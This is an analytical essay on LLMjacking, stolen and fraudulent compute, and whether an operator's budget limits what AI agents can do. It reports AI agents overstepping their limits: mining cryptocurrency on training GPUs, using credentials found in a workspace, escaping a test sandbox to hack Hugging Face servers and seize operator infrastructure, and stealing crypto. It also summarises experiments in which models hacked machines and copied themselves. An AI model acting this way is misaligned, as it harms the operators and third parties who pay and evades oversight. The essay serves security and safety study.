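Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it resembling that of cryptocurrency-mining software. The developers first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a configuration mistake or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning in different training runs. When they compared the times of the alerts with the training logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted graphics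 processors from training to mining, and in another instance it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

The developers say the mining raised their operating costs, but they don't give an amount, name the coin or say who would have received it. The recipient matters because the agent would gain nothing from mining unless it could spend the coins. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, which suggests that the agent mined as a means to some other end, but they published no logs that would show what that end was. The agent might instead have reproduced a mining script from its training data, or run a program that contained a hidden miner.

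Mining would also be a poor way for an agent to get more compute. This agent could already use the processors, and at Sysdig's ratio, a dollar of machine time yields about two cents in cryptocurrency.

The other case, from October 2026, involved far less money, but the researchers recorded it in more detail. In *RSIGym*, an agent tries to improve a weaker AI model and has $500 to spend on training, testing and similar services. The researchers pay for the agent's own inference through a separate account. Early in one run, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for that account in its workspace and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It checked its remaining balance before and after each request, and the balance didn't change.

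Another AI agent, which was monitoring the run, reported the requests, and the researchers stopped the run. By then Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests, using about 102,000 tokens worth $0.06 at list price.

The model had enough money. Six cents is about an eight-thousandth of its $500 budget, and the run had barely begun. Opus 5 spent an average of $382 in its five reported runs with the same budget and the same freedom to change the system. The model may have been trying to get access to more models, since the experiment's rules allowed it to generate data with only one outside model, another copy of Opus 5. But the balance checks suggest that it was also testing whether the requests were free.

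The budget software could not have stopped these requests because they never passed through the services it controlled. If nobody had been watching, only the other account's limits would have capped the agent's extra spending. An allotment therefore limits an agent's spending only if the agent can't reach any other credential billed to its operator.

In both cases the operator paid for all the compute, so *C* ≤ *M*/*p* still held. A student with $200 gains nothing from an agent that overspends its allotment, because the student gets the bill. The danger is greater for a rich operator. A company that allots an agent $500 but could afford $50 million relies on its software and staff to limit the agent, which could otherwise keep spending for a long time before the money ran out.

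### Agents that used third parties' machines

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used other organisations' machines. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't plan to release. It had switched off some safeguards and placed the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their tests.

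Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also ran code on a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and stored files in an account belonging to a user of another service. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI describes it as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

Other people were paying for these machines, so the agents did more than exceed an allotment from OpenAI, but they used the machines mainly to run scripts, pass messages and reach data. OpenAI doesn't put a value on the machine time, but it was probably worth little compared with what the agents cost to run. Even while they controlled servers at Hugging Face, the agents depended on OpenAI for their own inference, which ran on its systems at its expense. OpenAI ended that inference for the research model on 25 July.

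Some of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also looked for other models to use. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which an outside team published in September, about 700 agents carried out the attack. The team reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code that the agents had left on public websites, and found attempts to query other language models through Hugging Face's inference service. If those requests succeeded using someone else's credentials, this would be LLMjacking by agents that were not instructed to do it. The recovered code is better evidence of what the agents tried than of how much model use they obtained.

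The agents also took resources from their own operator, OpenAI. Their heavy use of a software store shared by OpenAI's research systems made it unavailable on 4 July. On 19 July, agents gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and created new network equipment there at OpenAI's expense.

The agents' training may explain what they did better than a shortage of money, which can't be the reason because OpenAI could easily have paid for every machine they used. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and that the training software sometimes rewarded them for it. An agent with that habit might take extra compute whenever it would help with its task, even if its operator could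 afford to buy it.

Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. In each, the test's instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which is different from running on those systems. The misleading instructions also make these incidents weaker evidence of a willingness to steal, because Claude had some reason to think its targets weren't real.

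Taking money would give an agent more flexibility than taking machines. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* describes a test in which an agent took cryptocurrency to pay a transaction fee that its task required. Such fees are usually small, but an agent could spend larger sums on compute from any seller that accepts cryptocurrency.

### Models told to copy themselves

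An agent would need somewhere else to run if its operator stopped paying. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested whether models could find somewhere by hacking (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). It told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working AI model on it, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

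Success rates ranged from 0% to 81% across models, excluding runs in which the model refused. The table gives both rates for seven of the ten models tested. Qwen models are open-weight models from Alibaba, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Model it had to copy | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
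| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, which Anthropic keeps on its servers, so its 81% success rate is for installing someone else's model. The best result for a model copying itself was 33%. Hosted models improved quickly, from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which would probably do better.

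A copy could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers prompted it once and didn't intervene again, although they had prepared all the machines and arranged for each copy to find the next one.

In the larger set of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% for the second copy in a chain and 6% for the third, again excluding refusals. At 6%, a copy would need an average of about 17 attempts to produce one successor. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts took equally long and the copy made them one at a time, it would have to survive for roughly 8 to 17 hours to replace itself. For the number of copies to grow, they would have to survive longer or succeed more often.

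Real targets would also be harder to break into. Each test machine had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and it stored login details where an intruder could find them. The agents didn't have to search for a target, and every machine had enough GPU memory to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The ShadowRay attackers found usable GPU clusters, so such machines exist, but the test doesn't show that an agent could find them by itself.

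Replicating onto hacked machines would let an agent run beyond its operator's budget, though the saving on each copy is modest. Air and colleagues put the rent of an A100, which can run the smaller Qwen models, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. An operator with $200 could pay for one copy for about four to eight days. A hundred copies would use up the same $200 in one to two hours, but on hacked machines the operator would pay no rent. The weights are free to download from Hugging Face, and some agents in the experiment got them there instead of transferring them from the original machine.

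The models in the test were told to copy themselves, so it measured their ability rather than their inclination. Evidence on whether models try to copy themselves without being told to is mixed. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although models' measured ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. They also cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. An agent without this inclination could still spread if its operator told it to and it obeyed.

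### Whether an agent has kept itself running

As of early December 2026, no agent is publicly known to have sustained itself on stolen compute. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems and out of their own test environments, but Sourbut (2026) describes full escape as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby" in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*.

To sustain itself, an agent would need a model that ran without its operator's money or help, and it would have to find replacement compute whenever somebody cut it off. OpenAI's agents controlled many outside machines but still ran on their operator's systems. The copies in Palisade's demonstration ran independently of the original machine, but on computers the researchers had provided.

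An agent might also sustain itself without copying any weights, by running its software on an ordinary server and using a stolen API key to access the model. But the key's owner or the provider could cancel the key, so the agent would have to keep finding new ones. Palisade's experiment didn't test this. Models have already performed parts of this process without instructions. Opus 5 used a credential it had found in its workspace, and OpenAI's agents collected exposed credentials and tried to reach outside models.

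The lack of a known case is stronger evidence against large outbreaks than against small ones. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incident as serious as the four it had already identified. But the transcripts came from sources such as its own tests and training environments, so the search couldn't reveal an open-weight model running on somebody else's hardware. Clark points out that the owner of an exposed server usually isn't watching it, and would see only an open port and unusually heavy use. A single agent could perhaps keep running on such a server for some time without anyone recognising it. A growing population of agents would have to keep breaking into new machines, which would make it much more likely that a victim or a security company noticed.

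## How long the access lasts and what ends it

An operator can run an agent on a stolen key only until the account's money runs out, a spending cap stops the requests, or somebody cancels the key. Suppose the key has a balance or cap of *K* dollars and a quota of *q* tokens a minute, and works for *T* minutes after the thief first uses it. The thief gets at most

*C* ≤ min(*K* / *p*, *qT*)

where *C* is the compute in tokens, *p* is the price per token, and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The operator's own money doesn't appear in this inequality. Somebody else's balance, quota and reaction time set the limit instead.

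### From the leak to the first misuse

API keys often have no expiry date, as Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* explains, so a stolen key works until someone cancels or replaces it. Cyble's *When AI Secrets Go Public* (2026) reports ChatGPT API keys in more than 5,000 public code repositories and on about 3,000 live websites.

Two experiments with deliberately exposed AWS credentials show how quickly thieves act. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes one by Entro, a company that sells protection for such credentials. Entro's researchers posted working keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The first visitor tried a key after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case. At first, one visitor checked how much the account was spending, and another listed the AI models it could reach. Visitors then tried hundreds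 of times to run models, but every attempt failed because Entro had restricted the keys' permissions.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, describes decoy servers that handed out fake credentials and raised an alarm when anyone used them. On 29 August 2026 a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials, and within ten seconds it was trying to call the cheapest text model that Amazon sells. On 3 September a machine in Brussels did the same, again after ten seconds. Both were probably running the same script, so this is good evidence of how fast one thief's software works but not of how fast thieves are in general. A thief who wanted a capable model wouldn't choose that one, so the calls may only have been a test of whether the credentials worked.

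The two experiments measured different intervals. Entro's 17 minutes includes the time thieves took to find the key, while the ten seconds began when the thief already had it. Neither experiment shows how soon heavy spending starts, because the researchers blocked every model call. The only evidence on that comes from reports of real cases, such as Unit 42's statement that thieves connected exposed credentials to a relay within minutes.

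### From the first misuse to cancellation

The time owners take to notice is the least well-measured part of the timeline and the most important, because most of the spending happens before they notice. In the known cases, it ranges from hours to weeks. The Mexican startup's $82,314 bill built up over two days, and the theft of $600,000 in credits from an AI-testing organisation went on for three weeks. Someone eventually noticed and publicised these cases, so they are weak evidence about the typical theft.

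Owners can be slow to notice a thief whose requests look like their own. Auth0, which makes login software, advises companies to establish what their normal usage looks like before looking for anything unusual. Billing data also lags, so an owner who relies on Google's budget alerts may get no warning for the first day. At the worst rate Mandiant reported, that day would cost more than $100,000.

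Decoy credentials can shorten the delay in detection to seconds, since nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. But they only help if the thief tries one.

Deleting a stolen key may not stop the thief immediately. The security company Aikido found that Google API keys could keep working for up to 23 minutes after their owner deleted them. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), the researchers ran ten trials over two days, each time deleting a new key and then sending three to five requests a second until Google's servers stopped accepting it. If a thief is using $100,000 of compute a day, 23 minutes costs the owner about $1,600. That is an unwelcome bill for a small company, but a small part of the loss if the theft has already lasted for days.

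Stolen session tokens expire, though not always soon. In the batch of stolen data that Okta examined, 94% of the Google tokens had not expired when criminals released the data, a much higher share than of the Anthropic tokens. Some of the unexpired tokens would have failed anyway, because companies can log out users whose credentials turn up in such a batch. A newer technique ties a session token to one device so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere, but Okta says websites have only begun to adopt it.

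### What each limit stops

The table shows how long a thief could keep using an account with a quota of 500,000 tokens a minute, which was AWS's default for Claude 2 in each region in 2024. It assumes the thief uses the full quota at $5 per million tokens, or $2.50 a minute.

| What stops the thief | Time until then | Tokens used | List-price value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid balance of $20 | 8 minutes | 4 million | $20 |
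| Monthly cap of $500 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 100 million | $500 |
| Monthly cap of $1,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 200 million | $1,000 |
| Owner, after two days | 2 days | 1.4 billion | $7,200 |
| Owner, after three weeks | 3 weeks | 15 billion | $75,600 |

A prepaid balance or a hard cap therefore protects even an owner who isn't paying attention. But a $200,000 cap, the highest of Anthropic's standard tiers, would have no effect here, because the thief could use only $108,000 in a 30-day month. An alert can shorten *T* only if somebody reads it and acts, and it has no direct effect on *C*.

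Quotas limit how fast a thief can use a model, but they usually apply separately to each model and region, so a thief who uses several of each can go several times faster than any one quota allows. Losing $100,000 in a day at $5 per million tokens would take about 14 million tokens a minute. Either Mandiant's worst-hit victims must have had much higher quotas than the one in the table, or the thieves combined several quotas or chose more expensive models.

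Limits can also rise during the theft. Johnson (2026), in *Threat hunters find Google API keys still usable 23 minutes after deletion*, points out that Google upgrades customers' billing tiers automatically. If the upgrade depends on past spending, a thief's usage could help raise the victim's limits.

In late 2026, prepayment is the main default limit on new customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini, though OpenAI's auto-reload weakens it. Anthropic's standard tiers also have monthly caps. Owners generally have to set any tighter cap themselves, and Okta notes that several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, let them. AWS has default quotas but no prepaid balance for a thief to exhaust. Default protection is therefore strongest for small new accounts and weakest for large, established cloud accounts, which are also the most valuable to steal.

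Requiring approval before a customer can use a model could in principle reduce *C* to zero on accounts that have never used AI, but thieves with enough control of an account have enabled models themselves. Sugue reports that Google and Mandiant now advise companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. Such an activation is an unusually clear warning for a company that doesn't use AI, though that company may also be the least likely to watch for it.

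Automatic detection of leaked keys can prevent a theft. GitHub scans public code for keys and notifies the companies that issued them, and AWS can restrict a credential when it finds that it has leaked. Tracebit's *Detection scenarios* notes that such scanning covers only known key formats in watched locations. It would not find a key that malware took from a laptop, like the working keys in Okta's batch of stolen data.

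Identity and payment checks at sign-up limit the number of fake accounts but have no effect on stolen keys. Prepayment makes the checks more effective, because an account with no credit can't be used to buy anything. Free trials and promotional credits weaken that protection. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts and tools for getting past identity checks. In *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases, Microsoft estimates that the group created about 750 million accounts. It says that better detection and the seizure of the group's infrastructure cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%.

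An account ban immediately stops all use of the account, whatever balance remains, but the provider has to notice the abuse first. Okta reports that some AI companies now detect hijacked accounts, log the users out and remove their payment cards, which stops auto-reload from adding to the loss.

### When one account replaces another

Cancelling a credential ends an operation only if the thief has no others. Sugue describes an intruder who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts inside a victim's cloud system, which Google and Mandiant call "burn and rotate". Closing one of these accounts would have done little while the intruder could still create more. Resellers do something similar on a larger scale, like the network that replaced its fake Claude accounts after each ban.

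For an operator who wants to keep an agent running, what matters is how quickly new credentials arrive compared with how long each one lasts. On average,

working credentials = new credentials per day × average life in days

If a thief obtains one key every day and each lasts two days, the thief has about two working keys at any time. If the thief obtains only one a week, the agent will be idle for most of the week. Faster detection therefore helps even when thieves replace the keys they lose, because halving a key's average life halves the number in use unless thieves find new ones twice as fast.

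Entro's experiment suggests that a published key attracts several thieves, which makes it harder for a thief to replace a lost key. Thieves using the same key share its quota and balance, and their combined usage makes the owner more likely to notice.

### Why exposed servers are different

A self-hosted model server has no token price, prepaid balance or spending cap. If it has no login, there is also no key to cancel, and no AI company can ban the user. Only *qT* remains in the inequality, and *T* can be very long. The access ends when the owner adds a login, blocks connections from the internet or switches the server off.

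The limit is *q*, which now depends on the owner's hardware. A powerful gaming graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second. With a model of 8 billion weights at one byte each, it can generate at most 125 tokens a second (1,000 / 8) in a single conversation, or 10.8 million a day. At 60 cents per million, which OpenAI has charged for GPT-4o-mini output, a full day's tokens would be worth about $6.50.

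At that rate, a thief would need about 42 years to use $100,000 of compute. The card can process several requests at once, which might raise the total tenfold, but a large stolen cloud account would still provide far more in a day than this server would in a year. The card also couldn't hold a model with 70 billion weights, even at half a byte per weight.

An exposed server suits an operator who needs a small model for a long time and doesn't want a traceable account. These servers are usually of modest value, but some belong to large GPU clusters, like those in the ShadowRay campaign, and others forward requests to commercial models, where access depends on the owner's account and its limits.

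### Who finally pays

The agent has already used the compute by the time anyone disputes the bill, so a refund changes who bears the loss but takes nothing back from the agent.

When someone uses a stolen key or cloud account, the provider normally charges the owner first. The owner can ask the provider to waive the charges, but Unit 42 considers the chance of recovering the money very small. Okta doesn't say whether any provider waived part of the charges behind the three large losses it lists. Insurance might cover a victim whose policy includes fraudulent use of metered services, but the published accounts of these cases mention no insurance claims. There is too little evidence to estimate how the total loss is split among victims, providers and insurers.

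When someone abuses free trials or leaves bills unpaid, the provider bears the loss from the start. Courts can order repayment, but the process is slow. The amount of restitution was still undecided when a judge sentenced Charles Parks four years after his fraud.

Who pays also affects which limits become standard. A provider that loses money on every fake trial has a direct reason to check sign-ups. It has less reason to impose hard caps on established customers, because a customer whose account is hijacked may pay the bill, and a cap can interrupt legitimate work. This may partly explain why providers screen new accounts more strictly than they limit old ones. Providers still have some reason to set caps, since they risk losing customers who receive a ruinous bill.

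### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The most prominent lawsuit over LLMjacking is Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft (2025) says it discovered the network in July 2024. Its members used stolen API keys to reach AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and bypassed their restrictions on harmful content. They sold access to others, who generated thousands of abusive images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

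Microsoft filed suit in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, as recorded in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). It initially sued ten people whose names it didn't know. A temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to its own investigators and won permission to gather evidence early.

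According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network reacted to the seizure by speculating about who the defendants were, blaming one another and posting personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Some wrote to the lawyers to accuse other members. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

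Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the defendants of breaking US laws on computer fraud, copyright protection, trademarks and racketeering, and seeks damages and an injunction. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again. The complaint also covers seven users of the service, three of whom had apparently not generated anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. The network's customers therefore included people who may simply have wanted free or cheap access.

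Microsoft also replaced 379 compromised keys and notified the customers, according to slides published by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Replacing the keys probably did more than the lawsuit to end the thefts already in progress, because a stolen key can work without any particular website.

In March 2025 Microsoft referred the Storm-2139 case to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol. As of mid-2026, Microsoft's list of cases included no arrests or sentences for Storm-2139. It did include some for other cases, such as the two to three years in prison that an Egyptian court gave members of a group that sold phishing kits. It is unclear whether the Virginia court has entered a final judgment against the four named Storm-2139 defendants. At least three of them would be hard to reach from the United States.

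Legal action is far too slow to limit what someone can do with a single key. Microsoft sued Storm-2139 five months after discovering the network, while the thief in hrbrmstr's experiment took ten seconds to try a stolen credential. A lawsuit can close a reseller that serves many customers, but the case against Storm-2139 evidently didn't end the trade, since Jet Night and the marketplace behind Operation Bizarre Bazaar were selling access in 2026.

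## Does stolen compute break the budget limit? The argument, premise by premise

The argument that stolen and fraudulent compute breaks the budget limit has five premises:

1. People with little money can get such compute.
2. They get a large amount compared with what they could buy themselves.
3. The access lasts long enough for an agent to finish a task.
4. More compute gives an agent more effect on the world.
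5. The people who get the compute are those whose budgets would otherwise restrain them.

The claims about access and amount are enough to show that *C* ≤ *M* / *p* is false for some operators, where *C* is the agent's compute, *M* the operator's own money and *p* the price of a unit of compute. Whether this matters depends on the other three claims. It would matter little if the access ended before an agent finished anything, if the extra compute achieved nothing, or if its users could have paid for it anyway.

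### Getting the compute

The claim about access has the most evidence. Stripe's user with 86,000 accounts never made a legitimate payment, exposed servers cost nothing to use, and Jet Night charges about $60 a month.

The best objection is that a poor operator may lack other things that theft requires, such as skill, time and a willingness to risk prison. Someone who has all of these could also steal money and buy compute with it, which would raise *M* and leave the inequality intact. On this view, stealing compute is just another way to profit from crime, and there was never a reason to expect a budget to limit criminals.

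But buying from a relay or opening a few extra trial accounts takes little skill, and far more people would do either than rob someone. So the premise holds, although nobody has measured how poor the users are.

### The amount

The largest thefts are weaker evidence for this premise than they seem, since they become known because they are large, and hundreds of customers may share the compute stolen from one victim.

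The batch of stolen data that Okta examined is probably closer to what an ordinary thief finds. It held 24 working AI keys, or about one for every 245 infected computers. The keys would be worth $480 in total if each had $20 of prepaid credit, or $12,000 if the thief could run each one up to a $500 monthly cap. Anyone could take the batch, so several people were probably trying the same keys.

Even these amounts are large for someone with very little money. If the stolen compute is worth *S* at list price, an operator with a budget of *M* has 1 + *S*/*M* times as much compute as before. With $12,000 of stolen compute, an operator with $200 has 61 times as much, one with $10,000 has 2.2 times as much, and one with $1 million has about 1% more. The premise is therefore true mainly for small budgets, the only ones the argument is about.

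### Time to finish a task

A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests how long a serious task takes. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and told AI agents to break into it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour.

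An agent that spends $11 an hour at $5 per million tokens uses about 36,000 tokens a minute. A quota of 500,000 tokens a minute would support about 14 such agents at once, so the quota hardly matters for a single agent, and the key's balance matters more. A key with $20 of credit would last less than two hours, while one with a $500 cap would cover almost three median runs. The Mexican startup's key worked for two days, long enough for three median runs one after another.

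An owner or provider might still cancel the key before the work is finished. The operator normally keeps the record of the work, so the agent can continue with another key, but only if that key gives access to a good enough model. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a thief who loses access to GPT-6.2 Astra and has only a Sol key may be unable to finish, however much credit that key has.

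The premise is weaker for tasks that last weeks. An agent running continuously at $11 an hour would use about $7,900 of compute in a month, which would require 16 keys with $500 caps. Some stolen accounts could cover that alone, and one known theft went on for three weeks, but an operator couldn't count on finding such an account. Exposed servers often stay available for longer, but most can run only small models. So access probably lasts long enough for tasks of a few hours or days, but longer ones need luck or a steady supply of new credentials.

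### From compute to effect

John Hultquist of Google thinks attackers use AI mainly to "gain a scale advantage over defenders". Sugue quotes him as saying that they do this with agents and "by stealing tokens from unwitting third parties". This is the most direct support for the premise that more compute lets an agent have more effect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents, which can use a large supply of tokens.

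Hacking scales this way because an operator can attack many organisations separately. At $168 an attempt, $200 pays for one attack and $20,000 for 119. If one attack in ten succeeded, the operator with $20,000 could expect about 12 successes, while the one with $200 would probably have none. Spending more on a single attempt may help much less. In Bai and colleagues' study of agents' token use, accuracy tended to peak at a moderate cost.

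The NCSC is more reserved about what attackers gain. According to Martin, the agency's view is that agent frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and are cheap to run in large numbers, but provide "no new capability". The frameworks exploited weaknesses security staff already knew about, and established good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

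This barely contradicts Hultquist, who was talking about scale. An earlier NCSC assessment also forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. If extra compute mostly allows more attempts at known weaknesses, an operator with little money who gets it can do more damage, but the victims will mostly be the many organisations with weak security.

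A week after that statement, the NCSC took a more alarmed view of the newest models in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, the same day as AISI's results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC piece as calling the models "a significant step up in cyber capability". The two statements are compatible because the November one described the tools used in actual attacks, while the December one responded to a test of models that most attackers hadn't used. In earlier tests, AISI had deliberately planted a way into the network, but according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody had done so for this one. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen before in its simulated networks.

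However, the improvement came from better models. Nothing in the published results suggests that Sol would have succeeded with a bigger budget. Stolen compute can give an operator new capabilities only when it comes with a better model than the operator could otherwise use. A stolen API key may well provide one, but an exposed server rarely will.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they argue that talk of "superintelligence" confuses capability, roughly what a system can do, with power, roughly how much it can change in the world. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that more capable models will inevitably be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and they look to institutions,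 incentives and regulation for safety. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argued that even capable systems gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices, and gave the continuing demand for radiologists as an example.

On this view, an agent can do more with stolen tokens, but people won't give it any more authority. A hospital won't let an agent run its radiology department just because the operator has obtained another $20,000 of compute. The same is true of any work that needs a contract, a licence or other people's trust, which includes most paid work.

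It is less true of crime. An intruder doesn't need the hospital's permission, and a thief gets resources without anyone's consent. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that institutions still affect how much harm follows, since a hospital with good backups recovers from an attack that would cripple another. That seems right, but it only reduces the damage from each attack, and extra compute would still allow more attacks. So this premise holds for harms an agent can cause by trying the same thing on many targets, but much less well for anything that depends on cooperation.

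### Operators whom money would have stopped

The premise about who gets the compute has the weakest support. Many known users weren't trying to save money. The Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accused could have paid but weren't allowed to buy access, and the hacking tool that Sysdig observed would probably have cost only a few dollars to run on paid compute.

Legally bought compute may also be cheap enough for a poor operator to do serious harm. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy cost $168, which someone with $200 could afford. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost $50. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had a median cost of $429. Air and colleagues make a similar point about self-replicating agents, which can use free models on hardware that rents for $1 to $8 an hour. If a few hundred dollars is enough to do serious harm, the budget limit fails to prevent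 it even when no compute is stolen.

The $168 probably understates the cost of a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the simulated network had no active defenders, and a misconfiguration gave the models some extra access at the start. A paying customer would face the safeguards, and so would most thieves, because a stolen key normally gives access to the same model with the same restrictions. For one attack on one company, those safeguards and the fear of being traced are bigger obstacles than money. Stolen access does make the attacker harder to trace, because the provider sees the victim's account or the relay's.

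Money becomes an obstacle again when most attempts fail. If only one attack in a hundred succeeded, each success would cost an average of $16,800. An operator with $200 couldn't pay that, but $20,000 of free compute would cover it. Because a single run is cheap, the argument is weaker for harms that need only one or two attempts, but it mostly holds for those that need hundreds. If prices keep falling, operators will be able to pay for the compute behind more harms, and stolen compute will matter less for those harms.

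A criminal who earns $5,000 from the first successful attack can buy the compute for the next 29 instead of stealing it. For profitable crimes, a small budget mainly delays the start, and stolen compute shortens the delay. A small budget would restrain skilled, poor operators for longer if their projects don't make money. This group includes some hobbyists, vandals and political extremists, as well as researchers and charities with little funding, who might do more good with extra compute.

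Such operators surely exist, but nobody has published a confirmed case of one using stolen or fraudulent compute to do something large with agents. The closest case is that of the visitor who pointed Strix at a French auction site. A list price of up to $350 might have put off someone poor, but nobody knows whether the visitor was poor, and Zenity blocked the attack. Victims and security companies usually can't see an attacker's finances, so the lack of a confirmed case isn't strong evidence against the premise.

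### Four cases

The effect on the budget limit depends on how the operator gets the compute. The table gives four cases, with values at list price.

| Case | Compute obtained | What limits it | Budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer spends $1,000 at 5–15% of list price | $6,700–$20,000 | The buyer's money, at a lower price | Loosened |
| An operator opens 100 accounts with $200 of credit each | $20,000 | The number of accounts that get past the provider's checks | Broken, if accounts are cheap to open |
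| A thief takes $1 million of compute in eight hours, once a year | An average of about $2,700 a day | The victim's quota and reaction time | Moved to the victim |
| An agent gets compute with no operator's help | No known case | What the agent can steal or earn before somebody stops it | Would be broken |

The buyer gets 1.3 to 4 billion tokens, compared with 200 million at the official price of $5 per million. That is enough for 133 to 400 agent tasks of 10 million tokens each, instead of 20. The amount is still proportional to what the buyer spends, so someone with no money gets nothing.

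Without caching, the $1,000 replaces only about $1,900 to $5,600 of input bought directly, if 80% of that input would otherwise have come from the cache. If half the answers also come from a worthless substitute instead of the genuine model, those amounts halve, and at the worst of these prices the buyer would have done slightly better by paying the provider.

The operator with 100 accounts depends much less on money. If each account costs $1 to open, the operator spends $100 and gets $20,000 of compute. If the provider closed nine in ten accounts before the operator used them, the operator would still get $2,000 of compute for the same $100. The operator breaks even if one account in 200 survives.

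The cost of opening an account is therefore crucial. If each account cost $20, an operator with $200 could open only ten, worth $2,000 in credit. Opening accounts also takes time. AWS gives half of its $200 credit only to customers who complete certain activities, and if each account took an hour, 100 accounts would take two or three weeks of full-time work. That would deter a casual user, but someone who wants the compute would still be getting $200 of credit per hour. So the budget limit fails where accounts are cheap and checks are weak. Elsewhere there is still a limit, but it is higher than the operator's budget.

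The $1 million theft is deliberately extreme. The victim whose access went to Jet Night's customers lost almost that much, but probably over a longer period. To steal $1 million of compute in eight hours at $5 per million tokens, a thief would have to use about 417 million tokens a minute, more than 800 times AWS's old default quota for Claude 2 in one region. Few victims could have a quota that high.

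One operator would also struggle to use so much compute. An agent like the one in AISI's test costs about $11 an hour, so the thief would have to run about 11,500 of them at once. Reselling the access is much easier, which probably explains why some of the biggest losses involve relays.

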